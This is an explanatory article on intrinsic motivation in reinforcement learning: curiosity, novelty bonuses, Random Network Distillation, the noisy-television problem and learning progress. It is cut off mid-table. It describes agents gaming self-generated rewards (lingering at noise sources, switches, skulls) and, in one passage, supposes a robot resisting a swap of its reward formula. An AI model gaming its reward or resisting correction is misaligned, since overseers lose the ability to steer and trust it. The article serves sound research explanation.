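# Curiosity, empowerment and other intrinsic motivation as self-generated reward

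## What self-generated reward is, and when a goal is an agent's own

In artificial intelligence, intrinsic motivation means giving a learning agent a reward signal that it computes from its own experience, predictions or abilities, with no outside score for doing a task. This signal is called intrinsic or self-generated reward. Extrinsic reward, such as points in a video game or credit for a correct sum, measures progress on a task that someone set from outside. Self-generated reward is used in game-playing programs, robots and, more recently, the training of language models. Researchers usually use it because an agent that looks for surprises, or for things it is getting better at, may learn something useful where the task score gives it no guidance. The practice also raises two questions that engineers mostly don't address. The first is whether a goal that arises this way belongs to the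 agent in any sense that a programmed task does not. The second is whether agents with such drives are harder to predict and end up further from what their designers wanted.

### Reinforcement learning in brief

Both kinds of reward operate within reinforcement learning, a branch of machine learning in which a program, called the agent, improves by trial and error. At each time step the agent is in some state, picks an action, and receives the next state and a number, the reward. *Reward Models in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Yu, Wan and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a simulated walker. Its state is roughly the position and speed of its joints, and its actions are forces on those joints. Its designers built the reward by hand from bonuses for staying up and moving forward and a penalty for effort. The agent's policy, written π, is the rule by which it chooses an action in each state.

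A good policy maximises more than the next reward. It maximises the expected discounted return:

$$J(\pi)=\mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\gamma^{t}R(s_t,a_t)\right]$$

Here $R(s_t,a_t)$ is the reward for taking action $a_t$ in state $s_t$, and $\mathbb{E}$ denotes the average over random outcomes. The discount factor γ, a number between 0 and 1, shrinks later rewards. With γ at 0.9, a reward ten steps away counts for about a third as much as the same reward now. So an agent can learn to give up a small immediate reward for a larger one soon after.

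The trouble is that many tasks pay nothing until the agent has got a long sequence of actions right. An agent that starts by acting at random may never reach the first payment, and then it has nothing to learn from. A self-generated reward can fill the gap. Yu and colleagues describe the common way of mixing the two signals, a weighted sum:

$$r=\lambda r_{\text{int}}+(1-\lambda)r_{\text{ext}}$$

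The designer sets λ. At λ = 0 the agent optimizes only the task reward, and at λ = 1 only its own signal. The combined reward can also be written as $r_{\text{ext}}+\beta r_{\text{int}}$, which is equivalent up to scale as long as λ < 1.

The rest of the learning system is unchanged. Andrew Barto, who wrote the field's standard textbook with Richard Sutton, notes in *Intrinsic Motivation and Reinforcement Learning* (2012) that the learning process works the same way whether its reward is intrinsic or extrinsic. It receives one number and adjusts the policy to increase that number. This made intrinsic reward easy to add to existing systems. It is also a reason to be a little wary of the word "intrinsic", since the word doesn't mark a difference in how the algorithm pursues reward.

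### Doing something for its own sake

The term "intrinsic motivation" comes from psychology, where Richard Ryan and Edward Deci define it as doing an activity "for its inherent satisfaction rather than for some separable consequence". A child who does maths homework because the problems are fun fits this definition, unlike one who does it to avoid punishment.

Psychologists needed the concept of intrinsic motivation because an older theory could not explain some of what animals do. In the 1940s Clark Hull traced all behaviour to bodily needs such as hunger and thirst. Reducing a need was the reward, and animals came to like other things only by associating them with rewards such as food and water. Barto describes several findings that do not fit this theory. Under some conditions, hungry rats would rather explore an unfamiliar space than eat, and they will cross an electrified grid to explore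 it. Monkeys press a bar for the chance to look out of a window, and Harry Harlow's rhesus monkeys worked for hours at mechanical puzzles with no food on offer. Learned association explains this behaviour poorly, because infants explore very soon after birth, before they have had much chance to connect exploring with being fed. Exploring also keeps its appeal when no food follows, whereas a learned association would fade.

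One response was to add a "curiosity drive" to the list of drives such as hunger. Robert White argued in 1959 that this stretched the idea of a drive too far. Nothing in particular ends curiosity the way a meal ends hunger, and an exploring animal seems to seek more of the stimulation that, under a drive theory, it should be trying to reduce. Daniel Berlyne tied curiosity to properties such as novelty, surprise and complexity, which computer scientists could use. These properties all depend on comparing one piece of information with another, such as what the animal sees now with what it saw before or expected, and a program can make such comparisons.

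Douglas Lenat's AM program used hand-written rules of "interestingness" as early as 1976, but present-day systems descend from the work of the computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber. In *Curious Model-Building Control Systems*, Schmidhuber (1991) defined curiosity as "the desire to improve a predictor of the reactions of an environment". His agent had a world model, a component that learns to predict what the agent will observe after each action. An earlier version, from 1990, rewarded the agent whenever the model's prediction was wrong. Schmidhuber recognized that in a partly random world, such an agent would seek out the unpredictable parts and keep earning reward there. The 1991 system therefore added a second component that estimated how reliable the model's predictions were, and rewarded the agent for changes in that reliability, in addition to any external reward. He tested it in an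 artificial world of 100 states whose reactions were partly random and partly lawful. The model's error on the lawful part fell up to ten times faster than when the agent explored by random search, though the test world was small and random search is about the weakest baseline available. Researchers in the field are still divided between rewarding prediction error and rewarding improvement in prediction.

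In *How can we define intrinsic motivation?* (2008), the roboticists Oudeyer and Kaplan sorted the many existing formulas for intrinsic reward into three classes. Knowledge-based rewards compare what the agent observes with what it knows or expects. Competence-based rewards depend on how close the agent came to reaching a goal it set itself. Morphological rewards depend on patterns among the current sensor readings, such as many channels changing together, without using memory.

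Four families do most of the work in practice:

- A novelty bonus pays for reaching states that the agent has seldom or never visited.
- Prediction-error curiosity pays in proportion to how wrong the agent's forecast of its next observation was.
- Learning progress pays for the speed at which the agent's errors shrink, or its competence grows, on some activity.
- Empowerment pays for being where one's actions can make the most difference to what one senses later, measured in bits of information.

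Oudeyer and Kaplan classify empowerment as a knowledge-based motivation, which is slightly odd because it measures what actions can do. They describe other competence-based motivations as almost unexplored at the time.

The early labels are still disputed. In *Sampling Is Not Curiosity*, Amayuelas, Piękos and colleagues (2026), including Schmidhuber, object that people now call a language-model agent "curious" when it only samples varied outputs from a fixed network. They would reserve the word for a system that predicts how its environment will respond, improves those predictions from what it observes during the task, picks actions because it expects them to improve the predictions, and retains the improvement afterwards. For example, an agent investigating a new material would qualify if it chose the experiment that would best separate its hypotheses and used the result to make the next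 choice, but not if it generated many hypotheses and tested them in no particular order. Amayuelas and colleagues state that their category concerns how the system computes, so an agent could meet every condition without its curiosity mattering to it at all.

### Three things "intrinsic" can mean

That last gap is easy to miss because writers use "intrinsic" in three senses and slide between them.

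In the weakest sense, a reward is self-generated if the agent computes it internally. On Barto's account this excludes nothing, at least in animals. A pat on the head becomes a reward signal only when the nervous system turns it into one, so every reward signal arises within the organism, including the ones psychologists call extrinsic. Oudeyer and Kaplan use another homework example to warn against confusing internal with intrinsic. A child who studies hard because he dreams of a certain job has an internal motive, but he is still doing the homework for the sake of something else. Belikov (2026), in *Intrinsic Motivation in Reinforcement Learning*, gives a stricter version, in which the reward may depend only on what the agent itself observes and never on hidden facts about the environment. Yet a program that reads its score off the game screen and rewards itself for points would seem to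 meet this condition, even though scoring points is clearly a task.

In a stronger sense, a reward is intrinsic if it is independent of any particular task. *Intrinsic Rewards for Maintenance, Approach, Avoidance, and Achievement Goal Types* (2018) describes such a reward as one that does not rely on knowing in advance which task-specific features the environment will contain. Oudeyer and Kaplan go further by requiring the reward formula to ignore what the sensor readings mean. A camera pixel and a battery gauge both produce streams of numbers, and an intrinsic reward may depend only on the statistical structure of those numbers. By this standard, a reward for finding whatever is surprising is intrinsic, but a reward for keeping the battery charged is not.

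In the third sense, the one psychologists use, the agent values the activity for itself. Most of the interest in the subject comes from this sense, but most of the formulas don't cover it.

A small change to one formula shows how far apart the senses are. Suppose a wheeled robot has a camera and a program that predicts the next image. If its reward is a constant times the prediction error, it seeks out things it cannot predict. Oudeyer and Kaplan also count the opposite formula, a constant divided by the error, as intrinsic, though it draws the robot to whatever it already predicts well, such as a blank wall. Both formulas run inside the robot, and neither mentions a task. If an engineer swapped one for the other, the robot would start to learn new habits, but nothing would become better or worse for it. Its battery would drain and its wheels would turn as before. If an animal's hunger were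 reversed in the same way, so that an empty stomach felt like a reward, the animal would starve.

The example shows that a reward can be internal and independent of any task without settling whether the robot values anything. It doesn't prove that a machine could never value anything. A more sophisticated robot that could foresee the swap might try to prevent it, because its present formula gives a low score to life in front of a wall. But that resistance would come from the formula the engineer happened to install first, and a robot that started with the other formula would resist the reverse swap just as hard.

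### Who judges, and by whose standard

In *Toward Enactive Artificial Intelligence* (2026), Banafsheh Rafiee and Richard Sutton, Barto's co-author on the textbook, split an agent's autonomy into two questions. They ask whether the agent can judge its own success, and whether the standards of success come from the agent or from somebody else. These questions are more useful than the word "intrinsic". Rafiee and Sutton draw on enactivism, a school in cognitive science that treats perceiving as something an organism does by acting, and that ties what the organism perceives to what it needs.

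The two questions give a rough scale for comparing familiar kinds of AI. A supervised image classifier fails both, because human labels supply both the standard and the judgment of whether an answer meets it. A classical planning program can at least check whether it has met its goal conditions, though usually only as a yes or a no, and a programmer wrote those conditions. A controller that steers toward a set target can measure from moment to moment how far off it is. A reinforcement learning agent can learn that an action was good because of what it led to much later, which Rafiee and Sutton count as a real advance on the first question. None of these systems makes progress on the second question, since someone else wrote the standard in each case.

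They rank language models at the bottom, with classifiers, as systems that cannot evaluate their outputs without outside signals. This is probably too hasty. Amayuelas and colleagues discuss a training method that gives a language model a bonus computed from how improbable its answers are under its own probability estimates, which is a kind of self-evaluation, though perhaps a crude one.

With self-generated reward, an agent can tell a good step from a bad one without an outside score, for example by tracking its own forecast errors. Whether its goals are its own is a harder question, and for Rafiee and Sutton, intrinsic motivation makes them only partly so. A robot can set itself the target of touching a ball without a programmer having picked that target. But a programmer chose the rule that made the target attractive, such as "prefer goals on which you are improving". The same holds for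 the most ambitious agent that Amayuelas and colleagues describe, the "open-ended" one. It decides which questions deserve investigation and may even propose its own benchmark, but in their framework predicted improvement still drives what it does.

Enactivists start from living things to explain how the standard itself could come from the agent. An organism stays alive only through its own activity, so some events are good or bad for it whether or not anyone is watching. Precariousness is the condition of a system that will fall apart unless it keeps acting to maintain itself. A bacterium is precarious, unlike a chess program. Enactivists hold that precariousness gives rise to a concern of the agent's own, which is a goal or standard that matters from the agent's standpoint and not only to the person who designed or observes it.

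How this applies to machines is unsettled. Rafiee and Sutton leave open whether self-maintenance in an artificial agent would concern its battery, its hardware or the skills it has learned. Belikov proposes an experiment with simulated agents that have an energy store, make weak and noisy movements when it runs low, and get no direct reward for eating. An agent rewarded for control over its surroundings should still seek food, because hunger reduces its control. If the experiment works, the behaviour would look much like an animal's. But an agent with an empty store would lose control, and therefore reward, which is a milder penalty than ceasing to exist.

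Intrinsic motivation research and enactivism treat bodily need in conflicting ways. Psychologists arrived at intrinsic motivation by noticing behaviour that bodily need could not explain. Oudeyer and Kaplan keep this distinction in robotics, and their stock example of a motive that is not intrinsic is the search for food or water to keep the body in balance. Enactivists look for the origin of an agent's own standards in exactly that kind of self-maintenance. The robotics definition of "intrinsic" reward therefore excludes the one ingredient that, for an enactivist, could make the reward the robot's own. Someone who doubts the enactive view can reply that people care deeply about music and mathematics, neither of which keeps them alive. The enactivist can answer that only a being with something to lose can come to care about music. Neither argument is decisive, so calling a reward "intrinsic"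 does not establish whether it is the agent's own.

### A formula in place of a result

The safety worry doesn't depend on how that dispute ends. An agent can pursue something stubbornly without caring about it.

A designer who writes an extrinsic reward specifies a result, even if clumsily. If the simulated walker finds a way to get reward without walking, anyone watching can see that something has gone wrong. This is reward hacking, which means raising the reward signal without achieving what the designer meant it to measure. Yu and colleagues warn that a badly designed reward function invites reward hacking and can lead to unpredictable behaviour. With a self-generated reward, the designer chooses a formula but leaves the result open. A formula such as "go where your forecasts fail" doesn't mention doors, coins or people, so what the agent will pursue depends on what it encounters.

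Belikov describes several ways an agent can collect intrinsic reward without doing anything useful. An agent rewarded for control can stay beside a switch with many positions, because the switch responds reliably and offers plenty of variety. Two agents that can exchange messages can both earn the highest reward available if one sends random symbols and the other answers each symbol in a fixed way, even though they communicate nothing useful. If an agent is rewarded for information about the state of the world and has a fair die, every throw earns the same ln 6, about 1.8 units, no matter how many times it throws. An agent rewarded for surprise can get stuck in a similar way watching television static. In Belikov's view, this problem affects every reward based on information and probably has no solution inside the agent. The suggested remedy is to have the environment impose limits, just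 as the need to eat interrupts even people with a gaming addiction.

These are examples worked out on paper, and an agent stuck at a switch is a nuisance at most. Extrinsic rewards surprise their designers too. Some self-generated rewards also fade with use. Where the world follows regular patterns, an agent rewarded for prediction errors learns to predict better, the errors shrink, and it moves on. So the two kinds of reward differ in predictability only by degree. But the agent at the switch is doing what its formula rewards, and nothing in the reward signal indicates a failure. Recognising the failure requires knowing that the designer chose the formula to make the agent explore. A test in a bare room also reveals little about a richer setting, where the same formula may favour something much more consequential than a switch.

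Four questions summarize these issues for any particular agent. What does the agent compute as its reward, and from which observations? Who or what chose the formula (a programmer, an evolutionary search, or partly the agent itself)? What does the agent lose, other than the reward, if its reward stays low? What did the agent do that nobody intended?

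## Curiosity as prediction error: game-playing agents and the noisy television

Much of the evidence about self-generated reward comes from video games, because some award points so rarely that ordinary reinforcement learning has almost nothing to learn from. The standard hard case is Montezuma's Revenge, an Atari game in which the player collects keys and treasure in rooms full of traps. Rewards can be hundreds of steps apart even under perfect play, and for years most published agents scored close to zero. Researchers tried to solve this by rewarding agents for finding the unfamiliar or the unexpected. They chose the formulas for this reward by hand, and none includes a term for keys, traps or points.

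### Counting visits

The simplest bonus rewards novelty. If N is the number of times the agent has visited a state, a common choice is 1/√N, which equals 1 on the first visit, 0.5 on the fourth and 0.1 on the hundredth. The square root is used because uncertainty about what an action does in a given state shrinks at about that rate as observations accumulate.

Plain counting breaks down on images. A game screen has so many pixels that an agent rarely sees exactly the same one twice, so nearly every screen has a count of zero and looks equally new. Bellemare, Srinivasan and colleagues (2016), in *Unifying Count-Based Exploration and Intrinsic Motivation*, got around this with a density model, a program that gives each screen a probability based on the screens it has already seen. They checked how much that probability rises when the model sees the screen one more time. For a strange screen,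 one extra sighting raises it a lot. For a familiar screen it hardly moves. Write ρ for the probability before the extra sighting and ρ′ for the probability after it. If the model behaved like a tally, with a count N̂ for this screen and a total n̂ for all screens, then:

$$\rho=\frac{\hat N}{\hat n},\qquad \rho'=\frac{\hat N+1}{\hat n+1},\qquad\text{so}\qquad \hat N=\frac{\rho\,(1-\rho')}{\rho'-\rho}$$

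The pseudo-count N̂ replaces N in the bonus. If seeing a screen once more raises its probability from 2% to 3%, the pseudo-count is about 2 and the bonus is about 0.7. If the probability rises only to 2.01%, the pseudo-count is about 196 and the bonus is about 0.07.

Bellemare and colleagues tested the pseudo-count on Freeway, a game about getting a chicken across a road. The pseudo-count was near zero when the chicken first reached the far side and then grew roughly in step with the true number of crossings, even though the cars were in different places each time. They also proved that the information a density model gains from one more sighting is at most 1/N̂. At a pseudo-count of 100, another sighting can add at most 0.01 units of information, while the bonus is still 0.1, so an agent given the bonus explores at least as much as one rewarded for information gain.

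In Montezuma's Revenge, the agent learned to get through 15 of the first level's 24 rooms within 50 million frames, and one run reached 6,600 points. *Count-Based Exploration with Neural Density Models* (2017) replaced the agent's rather crude density model with PixelCNN, a neural network that models images, to test whether a better density model improves exploration.

### The Intrinsic Curiosity Module

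Unlike a novelty bonus, which depends on where the agent has been, prediction-error curiosity depends on whether the agent can predict what its next action will do. In a straightforward version, a network forecasts the next screen pixel by pixel and the agent receives the error as reward. Pathak, Agrawal and colleagues (2017), in *Curiosity-driven Exploration by Self-supervised Prediction*, criticise this reward because an agent watching leaves move in a breeze can never predict where each leaf will be, so it stays curious about them forever even though they do not affect it.

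They wanted the agent to forecast what it can control, along with things such as another driver's car that it can't control but that can affect it, and to disregard the leaves. Their Intrinsic Curiosity Module works in four steps:

1. An encoder network turns each screen $s_t$ into 288 numbers, its features $\phi(s_t)$.
2. An inverse model takes the features of two successive screens and guesses which action the agent took between them. The encoder learns from the inverse model's mistakes, so it comes to represent whatever helps to identify the action. The leaves don't help, so the encoder has no reason to represent them.
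3. A forward model takes the current features and the chosen action and predicts the next features, $\hat\phi(s_{t+1})$.
4. The agent's reward is the forward model's error, where η is a scaling constant:

$$r_t=\frac{\eta}{2}\,\big\lVert \hat\phi(s_{t+1})-\phi(s_{t+1})\big\rVert^2$$

All these networks go on learning while the agent plays, so an event pays less and less as the forward model masters it.

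Pathak and colleagues tested the module in VizDoom, a 3D shooter that they used as a maze of nine rooms. In the hardest setting, the goal was about 350 steps from the start. Neither an agent without curiosity nor one that predicted raw pixels ever found it. The agent with the full module reached it in 66% of runs, which probably means two out of three, since the plots show three runs per method. When the researchers covered 40% of the agent's view with static in an easier version of the maze, the agent with the full module still got a perfect score, while the pixel-predicting agent struggled.

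The researchers also had the agent play Super Mario Bros with no game reward. It got more than 30% of the way through the first level and learned to kill or dodge enemies, presumably because an early death kept it in scenery it could already predict. It never got past a pit 38% of the way along, which takes 15 to 20 precise key presses to cross. Falling in ended the run, and the agent got no reward signal that the level continued on the other side. The researchers then moved the trained agent to Level 3 and let it keep learning. It got stuck at a hard spot, and the stretch before that spot stopped producing reward. With almost no reward left to learn from, its play got worse, which the researchers compare to boredom, and the average distance it covered fell from 319 to 97.

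### Fifty-four environments and no score

Burda, Edwards and colleagues (2018), in *Large-Scale Study of Curiosity-Driven Learning*, trained agents in 54 environments, 48 of them Atari games, with forward-model error as the only reward. They used the game score only to evaluate the agents afterwards. They also hid the signal that a game had ended, because it reveals information about the task. For example, an agent that earns one point for every step it stays alive will learn to play Breakout well without a curiosity reward.

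Agents that predicted raw pixels did badly everywhere. Agents using features from an inverse model outscored random play in 75% of the Atari games. Agents using features from a network with random, untrained weights did so in 70%, which surprised the researchers. Random play is a weak baseline, but in some games the scores were comparable to those of agents trained on the score itself. In Super Mario Bros, the curious agent, given more computing power than in the 2017 experiments, discovered 11 levels, found secret rooms and beat bosses.

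Breakout shows why curiosity can also raise an agent's score. The player bounces a ball into a wall of bricks, and each hit removes a brick and earns points. As bricks disappear, the remaining pattern becomes more complicated and harder to predict, so a curious agent keeps hitting bricks and earns points as a by-product. Losing the last life brings back the full wall, which the agent has seen many times. Burda and colleagues suggest that curiosity works here largely because game designers lay out games so that skilful play leads to new sights.

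That seems right, and it limits the result, because the 75% reflects how people design games at least as much as it reflects curiosity. Warehouses and hospitals aren't designed so that the most surprising action is also the most useful. Even in some games, such as Atlantis and Ice Hockey, the curious agent did worse than random play, either because the points had little to do with exploring or because the agent explored poorly.

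### A coin, a door and a television

The best-known flaw in prediction-error curiosity can be shown with simple arithmetic. Suppose an agent has two buttons. One flips a fair coin and shows the result as 0 or 1. The other opens a door, which always shows as 1. The agent's model predicts the number that will be shown, and the agent's reward is the squared error of that prediction.

For the coin, the best possible prediction is 0.5. It misses by 0.5 every time, so the squared error is 0.25 on the first flip and on the millionth. For the door, an untrained model might also predict 0.5 and give the agent a reward of 0.25. As the model trains, its prediction rises to 0.9 and then 0.99, and the squared error falls to 0.01 and then 0.0001.

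If the discount factor is γ = 0.9 and each push on the door halves the model's miss, all future pushes are worth about 0.32 in total, while all future coin flips are worth 2.5. An agent that maximises its return will therefore flip the coin for ever, without any fault in its learning algorithm.

Researchers call this the noisy-television problem, after a screen full of static. Schmidhuber designed the 1991 system to avoid it. In the large-scale study, Burda and colleagues tested the thought experiment by putting a television in a nine-room maze and giving agents an action that changed the channel at random. Without the television, agents trained on curiosity plus a reward at the exit typically learned to reach the exit every time. Adding the television slowed learning drastically, though some agents still succeeded eventually.

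They built that maze because they had not noticed the problem in their games. Soon afterwards, *Exploration by Random Network Distillation* (Burda, Edwards and colleagues, 2018) described it in the Atari game Montezuma's Revenge. The emulator used "sticky actions", meaning that it sometimes repeated the previous action whatever the agent chose. An agent rewarded for prediction errors ended up stepping back and forth between two rooms, and averaged 400 points. At the boundary, a single sticky action could determine which room appeared next, so the agent could not reliably predict a change that filled most of the screen.

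In *Curiosity-Critic*, Bhaskara and Wang (2026) built a cleaner test, a 30-by-30 grid in which every cell shows a picture of 200 black or white pixels. In half the grid, each cell's picture is fixed, so a model can learn it. In the other half, a new coin flip sets each pixel on every visit. Predicting 0.5 for a pixel gives a squared error of 0.25, so a model that does this for all 200 pixels has an error of √(200 × 0.25), about 7.07. After 35,000 steps, a model trained by a prediction-error agent had an error of 7.11 on the learnable half. It had learned nothing there because the agent had moved into the random half within the first few thousand steps and stayed. A model trained by an agent that wandered at random had an error of 2.35 on the learnable half.

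### Predicting a fixed random network

Random Network Distillation, the method named in the 2018 paper's title, still rewards prediction errors but changes the prediction target to one that does not depend on chance.

1. The designer creates a target network with random weights and freezes it. It turns any screen into a list of numbers. The numbers mean nothing, but the same screen always produces the same list.
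2. A predictor network learns to reproduce the target's output on the screens that the agent visits.
3. The agent's reward for reaching a new screen is the squared difference between the two networks' outputs.

The predictor's error is low on screens like those it has been trained on and high on others, so the error serves as a novelty bonus without any counting. The doorway in Montezuma's Revenge no longer traps the agent, because the predictor receives the screen the agent has reached and only has to match the target's output for it. It doesn't have to predict which room will appear.

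Burda and colleagues list four causes of prediction error: too little data, randomness in the answer, a model that is too weak or lacks necessary information, and training that fails to find the best model. Only the shortage of data indicates novelty. A frozen target removes the randomness, and a predictor with enough capacity to copy it removes the weakness. In a test on handwritten digits, the predictor's error on a digit fell only as it saw more examples of that digit. This matters because a predictor that learned to copy the target on every possible screen would end all curiosity.

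Combined with the game score, the method averaged 8,152 points on Montezuma's Revenge. The average human scores 4,753, and the best earlier method in the paper's comparison scored 3,700. The method was the first to beat the average human at the game without watching demonstrations or reading the game's internal state. One run visited all 24 rooms and reached 17,500 points. Even without access to the score, one run found 21 rooms.

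The agent still failed at anything that needed a long plan. The last room of the level lies behind two locked doors, and each key opens only one door. The player has four keys for six doors, so finishing the level means walking past easier doors to save keys for the last two. The agent spent its keys early and rarely finished the level.

*Go-Explore* (2019) soon broke the record with a different kind of system. It lists scores of 43,763 and 666,474 points for two versions, and about 18 million for its best result. Go-Explore returns to a place it has already reached and explores from there, rather than being rewarded for surprise. Part of its training ran without the random disturbances that many rival methods faced throughout, so the comparison somewhat favors it. A follow-up, *First return, then explore* (2020), beat the human world record of 1.2 million. Its developers had to fix a bug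 in the benchmark, which treated any score above a million as a loss of a million points.

### How far the remedies for noise go

A frozen target adds no randomness of its own, but the images can still be random. If the screen shows static, every frame is a new image with its own list of numbers to predict, and the predictor keeps making errors. In Bhaskara and Wang's grid, Random Network Distillation did almost as badly as plain prediction error when its networks received the pictures, with a final error of 6.84. The error was 2.22 when they received only the agent's position. The method therefore copes with noise if someone has chosen inputs that exclude it. An exact visit count, which also ignores the pictures, ended at 5.59, much worse than random wandering. Bhaskara and Wang attribute this to the count rewarding learnable and unlearnable cells equally, but random wandering doesn't distinguish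 between them either, so the gap remains somewhat puzzling.

Features from an inverse model exclude the leaves and the static that covered 40% of the maze view, because neither depends on what the agent does. They fail when the agent has a remote control that triggers the static, as Pathak conceded two years later in *Self-Supervised Exploration via Disagreement* (Pathak, Gandhi and Gupta, 2019). A plausible explanation is that static after a button press is strong evidence of which button the agent pressed, so the encoder learns to represent it. These features can also leave out important things that don't respond immediately to the agent's actions.

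In the 2019 paper, Pathak and colleagues' remedy was to train five forward models and reward the agent for their disagreement, measured as the variance of their predictions. Each model had different starting weights and a different random sample of the agent's experience. In the coin example, five models that have each seen a handful of flips might predict 0.2, 0.4, 0.5, 0.6 and 0.8, which gives a variance of 0.04. After thousands of flips they all predict about 0.5, and the variance is close to zero. Each model is still wrong by about 0.5 on every flip, but because the models agree, the agent gets almost no reward from the coin and moves on.

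Disagreement has drawbacks as well. It requires training and running several models, and until they converge, the agent earns reward from noise as it does from anything else. The models can also agree too soon. In *Principled Direction-Free Intrinsic Motivation through Model-Free Epistemic Free-Energy Estimators*, Furutanpey and Dustdar (2026) measured disagreement in a related design, an ensemble that estimates future returns and whose members all learn from shared targets. Disagreement had collapsed to around one ten-millionth. A reward that small would signal that nothing was left to learn, whether or not that was true, and they fell back on visit counts. Rewarding the absence of surprise does not help either, because in a static maze the agent can earn that reward by standing still. Researchers call this the dark-room problem.

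Information gain is the remedy with the best theory behind it. It pays for how much an observation changes the agent's beliefs about the rules of its environment. Elmoznino, Bhardwaj and colleagues (2026), in *Can In-Context Learning Support Intrinsic Curiosity?*, prove that, for an ideal reasoner, expected surprise splits exactly into two parts:

$$\text{expected surprise}=\text{information gain}+\text{irreducible noise}$$

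Surprise here is the negative base-2 logarithm of the probability the agent assigned to what it then saw, so an event with probability one half carries one bit. Each flip of a coin known to be fair gives one bit of surprise, all of it noise. Trying the handle of a door that seems equally likely to be locked or unlocked also gives one bit, but all of it is information, and a second try gives none. Belikov's agent with the die could collect reward forever because it was rewarded for information about the current state of the world. Information about the rules runs out once the agent knows that the die is fair.

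Exact information gain is impossible to compute in practice for anything as rich as a video game, because the agent would have to maintain probabilities over all the ways its environment might work and update them after every step. Elmoznino and colleagues asked whether a large sequence model could estimate it with less computation, since such models adjust their predictions to whatever is in their input without retraining. They proved that, for environments in general, no finite calculation from the model's predictions gives the right value on average. Their only positive result was for problems where an outcome depends on the chosen action and not on the current state, as when a scientist picks one experiment after another.

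Information gain, even when computed correctly, does not measure the risk of getting the information. In *From Curiosity to Competence*, Mantiuk, Zhou and Wu (2025) put an agent in a small grid with patches of slippery ice next to lava, where it could compute the expected gain directly. It discovered more of the grid than any other agent they tried, but it kept dying because it returned to the ice to learn how it would slide and ended up in the lava. An agent whose reward also included control over its next position explored most of the grid with fewer deaths per discovery.

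Bhaskara and Wang estimate the noise and subtract it from the prediction error. A second network learns how much error will remain on each cell after training, and the agent earns only the excess. The agent therefore earns nothing for the coin (0.25 minus 0.25) and 0.25 for the unlearned door (0.25 minus zero). After 400 steps, the estimate for the random cells was within 5% of the true value, and the final error of 1.86 was the lowest of any method not told in advance where the noise was. The test used a small open grid, and they have not yet tried the method on anything like a real game.

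In *Beyond Noisy-TVs*, Hou, An and Du (2025) still describe exploration with noise as an open problem, and their results support this. They measured how much of the range of positions and speeds an agent visited in a simple driving task, then added an action that replaced the agent's observations with random numbers whenever the agent used it.

| Source of reward | Coverage without noise | Coverage with noise | Relative drop |
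|---|---|---|---|
| Error in inverse-model features | 90.9% | 12.8% | 85.9% |
| Random Network Distillation | 45.5% | 28.0% | 38.5% |
| Ensemble disagreement | 91.2% | 61.0% | 33.1% |
| Learning progress (their method) | 76.5% | 67.0% | 12.4% |

Their own method, which rewards improvement in prediction, lost the least under noise. Its lead over the ensemble there is uncertain, because its results varied by about 15 points between runs and there were only five runs. Without noise, it explored less than the ensemble. Performance with inverse features fell the most, as one would expect in a test where the agent's actions control the noise.

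### Curiosity in current systems

Plain prediction error remains useful despite these failures. In *Building World Models from Intrinsic Motivation*, Keller, Kutscher and colleagues (2026) used each of 24 intrinsic rewards to drive exploration in the same agent, then tested how well the resulting world models supported tasks the agent had not practised. Rewards based on curiosity did best overall. In Craftax, a game of gathering materials and making tools, the simplest prediction-error reward was among the strongest, ahead of many that were more elaborate.

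The agents in that study forecast compressed features of a good world model, which filters out some of the clutter that made pixel forecasts fail. Craftax probably also offers few places where an agent can collect surprise endlessly. Whether simple curiosity is enough therefore depends on the environment, and a designer may not know in advance whether it contains a source of endless surprise like the noisy television. On the simulated bodies, many methods matched the performance of an agent trained on the task itself, but in Craftax the best method reached 51% of that standard.

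Success at training a world model is also weak evidence that animals work this way. In *Intrinsic Goals for Autonomous Agents*, an overlapping team (Kutscher, Keller and colleagues, 2026) trained a simulated fruit fly with 20 intrinsic rewards, including the curiosity module, Random Network Distillation and disagreement, and compared the results with recordings of real flies walking on a ball in the dark. A reward for acquiring a set of distinguishable habits matched the flies' turning and brain activity better than any of the others, including the curiosity rewards.

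### Skulls, long rallies and boring deaths

Once the Random Network Distillation agent had collected all the points it could reliably get in Montezuma's Revenge, it often stayed near things that could kill it. It jumped back and forth over a moving skull, slipped in and out between laser gates, and stepped on and off disappearing bridges. Burda and colleagues call this "dancing with skulls". The agent's reward has no term for danger, but they tentatively suggest that such moments are hard to reach and so remain rare in its experience, which keeps the predictor's error high.

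In two-player Pong, curiosity-driven players controlled both paddles. They had no reason to win and learned to keep the ball in play. The rallies eventually grew so long that they broke the emulator, which began cycling through background colours at random and stopped responding to the paddles.

Many of the curious agents learned to avoid death, which is their most misleading habit because it is easily mistaken for self-preservation. In the large-scale study, the agent received no signal that a game had ended. Burda and colleagues describe death there as just another transition, "to be avoided only if it is boring". It usually was boring, because dying returned the agent to an opening it could already predict. If each death had led to a new level, the same formula would have favoured dying. The agent on the ice comes close to that case, since it kept dying for as long as it was still learning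 from the ice. None of these agents is precarious in the enactivists' sense, because one that dies loses at most some reward and then starts again. Its survival habits are therefore no evidence that it has a concern of its own.

Each of these habits can be explained in hindsight from the reward formula, and the general tendency was clear decades in advance. An agent rewarded for prediction errors goes where its predictions fail, and stays there if they keep failing. Agents rewarded with game points can behave just as strangely. In *First return, then explore*, one version of Go-Explore learned to sacrifice lives to get past hazards because the game score had no penalty for losing a life.

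The details were harder to predict. To foresee that an agent would get stuck in a doorway, its designers would have had to consider what the emulator's sticky actions would do in the one place where a single repeated step changes the whole screen. That was possible for an Atari game, where someone can list every source of randomness, but it would be much harder for a robot in a house. Even in the game, the agent's behavior around the skulls would have been harder to predict, because which screens are rare depends on everything the agent has done so far.

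## Learning progress: a robot on a play mat and agents that choose their own goals

An agent rewarded for prediction error gets stuck at a source of noise because its errors there never shrink. An agent rewarded for learning progress is instead rewarded when its errors shrink. Schmidhuber tried a version of this in 1991 in a small artificial world, and in the mid-2000s a group at Sony's computer science laboratory in Paris built one for a physical robot. In *Intrinsic Motivation Systems for Autonomous Mental Development*, Oudeyer, Kaplan and Hafner (2007) put an AIBO, Sony's dog-shaped robot, on a baby's play mat with a toy it could bite and a toy it could bash, and left it to choose its own actions for hours at a time. They called this the Playground Experiment.

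### Paying for improvement

Suppose an agent can practise three activities. It has already mastered one, another is pure noise, and it can learn the third. The table gives its average prediction error in four rounds of practice and what it would earn under each kind of reward.

| Activity | Error in each round | Total reward for error | Reward for progress between rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mastered | 0, 0, 0, 0 | 0 | 0, 0, 0 |
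| Pure noise | 0.25, 0.25, 0.25, 0.25 | 1.00 | 0, 0, 0 |
| Learnable | 0.25, 0.15, 0.08, 0.04 | 0.52 | 0.10, 0.07, 0.04 |

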